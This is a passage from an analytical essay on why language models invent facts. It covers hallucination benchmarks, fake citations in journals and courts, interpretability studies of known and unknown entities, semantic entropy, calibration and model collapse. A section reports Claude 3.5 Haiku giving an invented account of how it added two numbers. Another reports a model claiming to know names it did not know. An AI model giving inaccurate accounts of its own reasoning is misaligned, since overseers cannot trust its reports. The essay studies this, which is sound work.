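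Those who think that models only borrow their contact with the world, such as Floridi and colleagues, can reply that the theorems assume a model can't tell true unseen statements from false ones, as one would expect of a system that can't go and look. Das and Srivastava come close to agreeing when they describe hallucination as a consequence of innovation "in the absence of semantic feedback". A system that has only text also can't check a fact that appears once in its training text. If the obituary has the wrong date, the historian could check it by visiting the grave.

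The point about the obituary is fair, but copying a wrong date from it is an ordinary error, and the historian would make it too if she stayed at her desk. That error doesn't explain why a model invents a date when it has no obituary to copy. Checking also doesn't always require going beyond written documents, since a birth register would be enough to check the obituary.

Lack of contact with the world can therefore explain why a model is missing a fact, but not why it answers anyway. Explaining that requires something like imitation of confident text or a reward for guessing. If developers trained a model to say "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar birthdays, it would stop inventing them without gaining any new connection to those people.

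## How often current models make things up

When current models don't know a fact, some mostly say so and others mostly guess. The best public comparison is AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures AI models. The firm's *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm published 600 of them and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy and released the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so the models don't seem to have memorized the public ones.

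### Wrong answers and missing answers

A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. This matches Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule at $t = 0.5$.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which ignores the questions a model got right:

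$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67 at maximum effort, with 79% of its answers right. One can calculate the rest from these two figures. The share of wrong answers must be about $79 - 67 = 12$%. Since the model failed to get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate is about $12/21$, or 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

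Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort, had a rate of 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest rate on the test, about 4%. So the model with the best net score guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra and far more readily than Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still have a higher net score. Suppose one model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10. Its hallucination rate is 100% and its net score is 80. A second model answers 20 correctly and 4 wrongly, and declines the other 76. Its hallucination rate is 5% and its net score is 16. The first model gives more than twice as many wrong answers, but also far more correct ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how likely you are to notice it.

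Gemini 4 Carbon is less extreme than the second model, but its caution still seems to leave many questions without a full answer. The three highest net scores all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest of these is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore scored at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly and gave a partial answer or none to at least about a third. The third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests that it has 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can presumably answer very few of the questions correctly, but it evidently declines to answer most of the rest.

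AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, so it doesn't measure how often a model is wrong when it can search the web. Its questions are hard, and Artificial Analysis has removed the easiest, so the result doesn't mean that 12% of what Claude Fable 5.2 says in an ordinary conversation is false. The test also doesn't cover long answers, or summaries that misreport a document the user supplied. The firm checks for misreported documents in a separate test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, which gives no credit to work that contains a material claim the source documents don't support, even if the work meets every other requirement.

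### What a spread from 4% to 59% says about grounding

One of these models guesses 4% of the time and another 59%, though all of them learned largely from human writing. The lack of a connection to the world can't explain this difference, because all the models share it. If that lack made models invent facts, one would expect them to do so at roughly similar rates.

The rate can change even within one model. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% at medium effort. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and it is hard to see how that would change what the model's words refer to.

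Rates have also changed quickly. In November 2025, all but three of the models that Artificial Analysis tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were barely above zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of more than 75%. A year later, another Google model's rate was 4%. The questions were not quite the same, but the firm removed ones that had become too easy, and right answers don't count towards the rate.

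Better grounding seems unlikely to explain Gemini 4 Carbon's results. Companies also train models on images and with automatic checks, and perhaps Google does more of this, but a better connection to the world should mainly help a model know more. Gemini 4 Carbon seems to know less than Claude Fable 5.2, or at least to answer fewer questions correctly, and stands out because it declines to answer so often.

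It is more plausible that a missing connection to the world only leaves models with gaps in what they know, and that the spread shows how they handle those gaps. In that case, something else decides whether a model guesses, as with the unfamiliar birthdays. Direct contact with the world also wouldn't fill many of the gaps, since hardly anyone learns a subject like tax law that way.

The spread shows that a model can learn mostly from text and still rarely guess. It doesn't show that scoring rules are the cause, because Artificial Analysis measures only how models behave. Two companies could get different results because of their example answers, their rewards or the instructions they give the finished model.

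### Findings that expired

Error rates for language models go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same set-up on all the models and fitted a trend line to see how the effect changed with release date. They called a finding expired if, by the end of September 2026, the trend line had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less.

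| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Older findings about how often models invent references no longer hold. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026) puts the leading models' rate of invented references at or near zero in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study.

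The high rates in Naboulsi's experiment seem to conflict with this, but Naboulsi used openly available models rather than the leading commercial ones, chose many questions for which real sources were hard to find, and counted answers with any fake citation, which gives a higher figure than counting individual citations. Queen and Zou themselves say that some models still invent references. An effect can remain strong in particular models even when the finding no longer fits the overall trend they report.

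Models still make errors in niche fields and invent names for software packages, though less often than before. Both the statistical view and the view that models depend on people predict more errors on niche subjects, so this pattern favors neither.

The study's main weakness is that it drew its findings from widely cited papers. Developers read those papers too and may have fixed the failures they describe, so the 44% may not hold for little-known problems.

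Most published research can't keep up with this pace. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the comparison appeared online. For publications from 2026, the figure was 531 days, or over 17 months. Queen and Zou found that most of the effects they tested had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. As an example, Turner cites an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One* which reported that doctoral students consistently outperform "generative AI" on some kinds of exam question, but which tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

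### Easy questions, asked again

A model can also sometimes get a question wrong even though it is able to answer it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind built for this. The test has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

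On a single attempt, the top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right, and all five solved every family at least once. When Kelly and colleagues required a right answer every time, across repeated runs and related prompts, the top five solved an average of 85.8% of families. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

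Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time ($0.97^4$). The drop still matters to anyone who wants a model to do the same job thousands of times without supervision.

GPT-6.2 Astra's first place is compatible with its 59% on AA-Omniscience because the tests measure different abilities. The number of mugs is visible in the picture, so a good score doesn't depend on declining to answer at the right times, and a miscount is a hallucination only in the broad sense.

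The best model's failure rate on easy questions in general is surely lower than Rojas's figure of roughly one in thirteen. That figure comes from an exam by Kelly and colleagues, who kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd. The exam also leaves out tools and conversations of more than one turn.

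Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text and symbols. This is some evidence that the models perceive images poorly, and people who think models are poorly connected to the world might take it as support. But the models made these errors when they had the relevant picture, so the errors can't explain why a model without a picture or a document invents a court case.

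The British fact-checking charity Full Fact also repeated its questions, but chose ones that a voter might ask, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. For its first benchmark report of 2026, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then marked the answers to 22 questions by hand on whether they were accurate, up to date, consistent, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic matters.

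Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions. But chatbots often gave old figures or policies as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases they were plainly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Giving an old benefit rate is usually an ordinary error. It is also the kind of mistake best explained by being cut off from the world, as with Cojocariu's settlers on Mars. The report covers only 22 questions, mostly about British public life, so it is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them.

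### Fake references in journals and courts

Tests use prompts that researchers chose, so their error rates may differ from those at work, where people may use older models or ask for different things. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers for citations of works that don't exist. These rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that had taken up AI quickly and in papers whose style suggested AI help. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

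This doesn't contradict Queen and Zou. The papers date from 2025 or earlier, so their authors used older models. Even a low rate also produces many fake references when millions of people use the tools. Yin's count leaves out real references that don't support the claims they accompany, which are much harder to find automatically.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter,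 though late additions may raise that number.

Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The decline is more impressive if lawyers are using AI more, as they seem to be. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing colleagues fined, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

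Charlotin's database can't provide a hallucination rate, since nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database misses fakes that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easiest to get.

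Judges don't always notice these errors either. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on AI in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, with two invented cases and two misrepresented ones. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back.

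## Whether a model can tell when it does not know

A model can decline the right questions only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Floridi and colleagues hold that a system without access to the world can't tell a plausible sentence from a true one. If this is strictly true, a birthday the model remembers and one it invents should look the same inside the model. Researchers can test this by reading and altering the model's internal numbers while it answers.

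### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied small open models, mainly two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database and had each model complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known to a model if it got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

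They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal state down into a few active "directions" out of a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognize. To find ones that mark unfamiliar names, they gave each direction a separation score:

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

Here $f_{\text{unknown}}$ and $f_{\text{known}}$ are the shares of unknown and known names on which the direction is active. A direction active on every unknown name and no known one would score 1. In the smaller Gemma model, one high-scoring direction is active on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song, and a matching direction for known names is active on "Yellow Submarine".

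To test whether the model uses these directions, Ferrando and colleagues altered them and asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined nearly all of them when they strengthened the "unknown" direction, and far fewer than usual when they removed that direction from the network's weights. Strengthening the "unknown" direction even made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born, while strengthening the "known" direction made it give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Overall, though, strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger models.

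Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, before any fine-tuning. The model's ability to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names therefore seems to come from learning to predict text. Fine-tuning then apparently connected this ability to refusing, since Google had included examples of refusals in the training.

### When the name is familiar and the fact is missing

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. When they gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person.

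In the chat format, internal features that promote a "can't answer" reply are active by default. An unfamiliar name makes them more active. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

To test this, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Underspecified".

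This mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

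The model had evidently recognized Karpathy's name but did not have the fact the user wanted. The invented precedent, *Harrow v. Penlee Estates*, may have a similar cause, since the Court of Appeal and landlord and tenant law are both familiar subjects, but that is a guess.

The circuit only partly explains whether the model answers. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not by itself make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, the interventions in both studies rule out the strict prediction, at least for these models, because something inside them distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones and affects whether they answer.

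### Asking the same question ten times

Researchers can also look for signs that a model doesn't know something without examining its internals. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is a good sign that it didn't know. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure this kind of inconsistency.

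Their program samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when somebody asks for the capital of France. Another language model makes that judgement. The program then calculates how spread out the answers are:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i) \ln P(C_i)$$

In the simplest version, $P(C_i)$ is the share of the answers that fall in group $C_i$. (A fuller version also uses the probabilities that the model gave to its answers.)

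Suppose a lawyer's software asks ten times which case settled the law on flooded flats and deposits. Five answers name *Harrow v. Penlee Estates* in various wordings, three name a second case and two name a third. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03.$$

The entropy would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if all ten answers named different cases, and 0 if they all named the same case, however they were worded. Without the grouping step, ten wordings of one correct answer would count as ten different answers. The software can decline to answer whenever the entropy is above a limit such as 0.8.

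The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. If the model has learned a wrong date from a widely copied web page, it gives that date all ten times, so the entropy is 0 and the method does not flag the wrong answer. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this limit in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) and added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. The method can also raise false alarms. When asked about the launch of a television service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the program treated these as different answers.

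Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, it ranked the right one as more certain 79% of the time (an AUROC of 0.79), where chance is 50%. Asking the model whether its own answer was true ranked the right one higher 69.8% of the time. The models are now old, with at most 70 billion parameters, but the comparison is interesting because their answers already contained information about which were right, and asking the models recovered less of it than semantic entropy did.

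### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

The same ten samples can show how confident a model is. If seven of them agree, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. The model is calibrated if such answers are right 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models are calibrated in this sense surprisingly often, although nobody trained them to be.

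Their explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining tends to remove miscalibration. But a model can correct its overconfidence in an answer it could word in many ways only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. This is feasible when the answer is the name of a capital city, but not when it is the result of a long calculation and depends on the steps.

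The theory therefore predicts good calibration only for base models that answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-trained models were not reliably well calibrated either.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the finding that instruction training and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. One reason, according to work reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that the models that score answers during RLHF often give higher scores to confident answers, whether right or wrong.

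Rewards that depend only on correctness can do similar damage. Suppose that on some type of question a model's best answer is right 60% of the time and its second-best answer is right the other 40%. A calibrated model gives the two answers in those proportions, so it is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52$% of the time. It would be right 60% of the time if it always gave the best answer, so training with a verifiable reward pushes it towards doing that. Ten samples would then agree, so the model would look 100% confident while being right only 60% of the time, and semantic entropy would stop working on these questions too.

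Recent measurements fit this. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $b$. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found errors above 0.3 on mathematics problems for every model it evaluated before further training, mostly from overconfidence. Training with verifiable rewards then made the overconfidence worse. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), a small model trained with reinforcement learning rated its own answers slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47.

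Developers can repair much of this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took models that had already been through reinforcement learning and fine-tuned them further on answers they had written themselves. The average calibration error was 0.034 and the AUROC was 0.879, compared with an AUROC of 0.809 for reinforcement learning alone. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone made models repeatedly state a few high confidence figures. Fine-tuning the models for calibration before reinforcement learning reduced this without reducing accuracy. Reinforcement learning probably distorts the signal without erasing it, although the extra fine-tuning could have taught the models some of it again.

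### An invented account of an addition

A model cannot necessarily describe the signals that affect its answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. One pathway inside the model estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out the last digit from a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave the correct answer, 95.

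When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model, only the same two pathways as before. The explanation is a confabulation even though the answer is right. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through one process and learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

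People also confabulate reasons for their own behavior, according to a long line of psychological research cited in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). Contact with the world evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate account of one's own thinking.

### Reports of injected thoughts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested self-reports directly. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on ordinary text, and added the difference to the model's internal state during an unrelated conversation. The model had to say whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have given the concept away.

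In another experiment, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply. The model normally described the word as an accident, but if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its internal state beforehand, it described the word as intended. The model was apparently checking its earlier internal state and not just rereading the conversation. Lindsey calls this ability "highly unreliable". The models tested date from 2025.

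Singh and colleagues doubt that detecting an injection shows self-monitoring. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had seemed to detect injections also reported them here. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models still couldn't reliably tell the cases apart. They may just have been sensitive to anything unusual.

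In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues compared what a network contains with what it reports. They disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, to identify the sentence. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of the base model's training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even on an untrained network of random numbers, the probe scored 37.2%, still above chance, so a disturbance seems to leave an easily readable trace. A model that learns to report this trace may be unable to report anything else about its own processing.

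Other states go unreported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a "pain state" that changes a model's behavior and that a probe can still detect where the model forms its answer. Researchers could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training it hardly ever reported the state more often than matched controls did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), however, reports that after long training on a decision task, models began to describe their learned preferences accurately, though nobody had trained them to describe anything. In the accurate models, deciding and reporting relied on more similar parts of the network. Van Duijn and colleagues consider the evidence for privileged access mixed overall.

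Ferrando and colleagues asked a small model whether it was sure it knew a name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its internal directions separated known names from unknown ones. When deciding whether a model should abstain, it is therefore safer to measure this internal signal than to ask the model.

### Abstaining without a person present

None of these signals connects the model to the world. The direction for a known name indicates that the training text covered the name, and agreement among ten answers shows only that the model is consistent. Both can miss a mistake in the training text or a change that came after it. Cojocariu's model on Mars could give the same wrong advice, to get fresh air, in all ten answers. Floridi and colleagues are right that checking such a claim requires something from outside the model.

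But part of the argument that models depend on people is that errors go uncorrected where people have written little, and that is where these signals are most useful. A program can take ten samples and decline to name a precedent without human supervision. This doesn't supply the missing case, but it keeps *Harrow v. Penlee Estates* out of the draft.

How well this works on unfamiliar subjects depends on the signal. Ferrando and colleagues' directions worked across players, films, cities and songs, but the researchers had picked them because they worked on all four. In a stronger test, the "unknown" directions were more active, as expected, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. A separate direction predicted wrong answers about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of only 0.73.

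Classifiers trained on labeled examples transfer less well to new data. Farquhar and colleagues trained one to predict errors from a model's internal state, and it got worse when the questions came from a set it was not trained on. Naboulsi cites a probe for detecting deliberately misleading answers that failed on unintentionally misleading ones. Semantic entropy needs no labeled examples, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across three families of models. It also beat simpler checks on 150 claims from biographies GPT-4 wrote, but most of the evidence for it comes from questions with short answers.

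Someone still has to choose the entropy above which a system declines to answer, and test that choice on questions with known answers. For legal precedents, those answers could come directly from an official register.

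## What happens when models learn from their own output

Sampling a model ten times can reveal that it is unsure, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks. Training a new model on an old one's answers has the same limitation, since the answers contain only what the old model learned, worked out or made up. When researchers repeat this over several generations, the models tend to lose variety and accuracy, which is known as model collapse. These experiments are the most direct test of whether models need human text, because they remove it from the training data.

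### Refitting a bell curve

The simplest example doesn't involve language. Suppose that adult heights follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. Measure $n$ people and fit a bell curve to the results. Then throw the measurements away, draw $n$ made-up heights from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. If you always choose the curve that makes the data most probable, the expected variance (the square of the standard deviation) after $k$ rounds is

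$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

The variance shrinks because each fit measures the spread around the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does. With $n = 100$, the variance falls by 1% each round, and about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds.

By then, the standard deviation has fallen from 7 cm to about 4.2 cm. If the average is still 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm has fallen from about one in 500 to about one in a million. The curve still describes people of ordinary height fairly well, but very tall people have practically disappeared from it.

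Statisticians can correct the formula so that the expected variance stays the same. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Random gains and losses multiply, so a 50% loss followed by a 50% gain leaves 75% of the original variance. The average stays the same because a few runs produce very wide curves while nearly all the others narrow.

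Rare facts disappear in a similar way. Suppose that one training sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain village, and that the model learns this frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the village is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If none does, the next model gives the village a probability of zero, and later models can't recover it. A city that appears in one sentence in 100 has only about a 0.004% chance of vanishing in the same round. A birthday that appears in a single obituary would be among the first facts to disappear.

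### Nine generations of a small model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested language models in a 2024 *Nature* study. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They gave it passages of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this artificial text and repeated the process for nine generations.

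The researchers scored the models on real Wikipedia text by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, which left the later models much worse than the first but still better than one with no fine-tuning. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly, although these models also trained for twice as many passes through the data.

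The ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers by writing about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Over the generations, the models wrote more of the text that the first model was very likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced.

Learning from model output could turn a confabulation into an ordinary error. Suppose one model invents the case *Harrow v. Penlee Estates* and the next learns it from its training data. The new model may then name that case every time, so repeated sampling would no longer reveal the mistake.

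The set-up probably exaggerated the loss of variety. The models generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and tends to leave out unusual ones. In the main experiment, each generation also trained without any of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers need to preserve the original data and keep getting new data that language models didn't write. A check from outside the model might replace one or both of these requirements.

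### Keeping the original text

Old data stays on the internet after a company trains a model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the old data with model output and adding the output to the old data. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

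They also proved a result about linear regression, which predicts a number from several inputs, such as a flat's rent from its size, floor and distance to the station. Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $T$ the number of data points added per round, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the random noise in each data point. After $n$ rounds, the expected squared errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{add}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \cdot \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

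If the model's output replaces the old data, the noise in each round adds the same amount of squared error to what is already there. If the old data stays, round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise moves the fitted model $1/i$ as far and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total added error is then the first round's error times $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$, a sum that never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

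Adding also gives the later models more data, which might explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore tried a third arrangement, in which each model trained only on its predecessor's output, but in growing amounts. The table gives the regression error after 100 rounds as a multiple of the first model's error. It also gives the smallest language model's loss after four rounds. A lower loss means better predictions, and the first model's loss was 1.82.

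| Training data | Regression error, 100 rounds | Language model loss, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, fixed amount | 100 times | 2.39 |
| Latest model's output, growing amount | about 5.2 times | 2.18 |
| Original data and all later output | about 1.6 times | 1.74 |

In the regression case, the original data makes up only 1% of the total after 100 rounds, but the error is still close to where it started. This is strong evidence against the idea that models inevitably decay as synthetic text spreads. But the extra data in the regression case still only did harm, even though the error stayed bounded. With images of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline without stopping it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

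The original stories came from TinyStories, a collection written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had themselves learned from people. The experiment shows that keeping a fixed original prevents drift away from it, whoever wrote it, but doesn't show that the original is true.

Other researchers seem to disagree about whether keeping the original data is enough. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in another regression setting that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that enlarging the training set stops helping. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that error grows without limit, so both results can be right. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled and then leveled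 off, and only one called it collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider total collapse very unlikely. Using a simple model in which each generation redraws the whole dataset, and assuming roughly a quadrillion tokens of available text, they estimate that trillions of generations would pass before anyone noticed total collapse beginning. They take the loss of rare material much more seriously. By the same arithmetic as in the village example, an item that appears once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first redraw, however large the dataset is.

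### How much new human text is enough

Old text contains no information about anything that happened after people wrote it, so a model needs new information to keep up with changes in the world. Training on old text might keep Cojocariu's model on Mars from collapsing, but the model would still recommend fresh air because the text describes life on Earth.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a loop in which each round adds both new real data and new synthetic data to everything collected so far. If $\alpha$ is the share of each new batch that is real, and $p$ is how fast the learning method improves on clean data, they prove that after $t$ rounds the model's distance from the true distribution is at most about

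$$t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)}$$

Any constant share of real data therefore brings the model closer to the truth, but progress can be very slow if the share is small. For a method that would learn faster on clean data, halving the guaranteed error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds with $\alpha = 0.1$, and four times as many with $\alpha = 0.5$. The proof assumes that the real data is representative. If the data is always biased in the same way, the model converges to the bias.

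Even a small amount of outside data can prevent collapse. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied simple statistical models, including one that describes a row of switches, each either up or down. When they repeatedly refitted this model to its own output, it ended up producing only rows with every switch up or every switch down. Adding a single outside example to the 50 self-generated ones in each round prevented this. One example per round doesn't teach the model much about the switches, so the result doesn't show that this little outside data is enough to make a model accurate.

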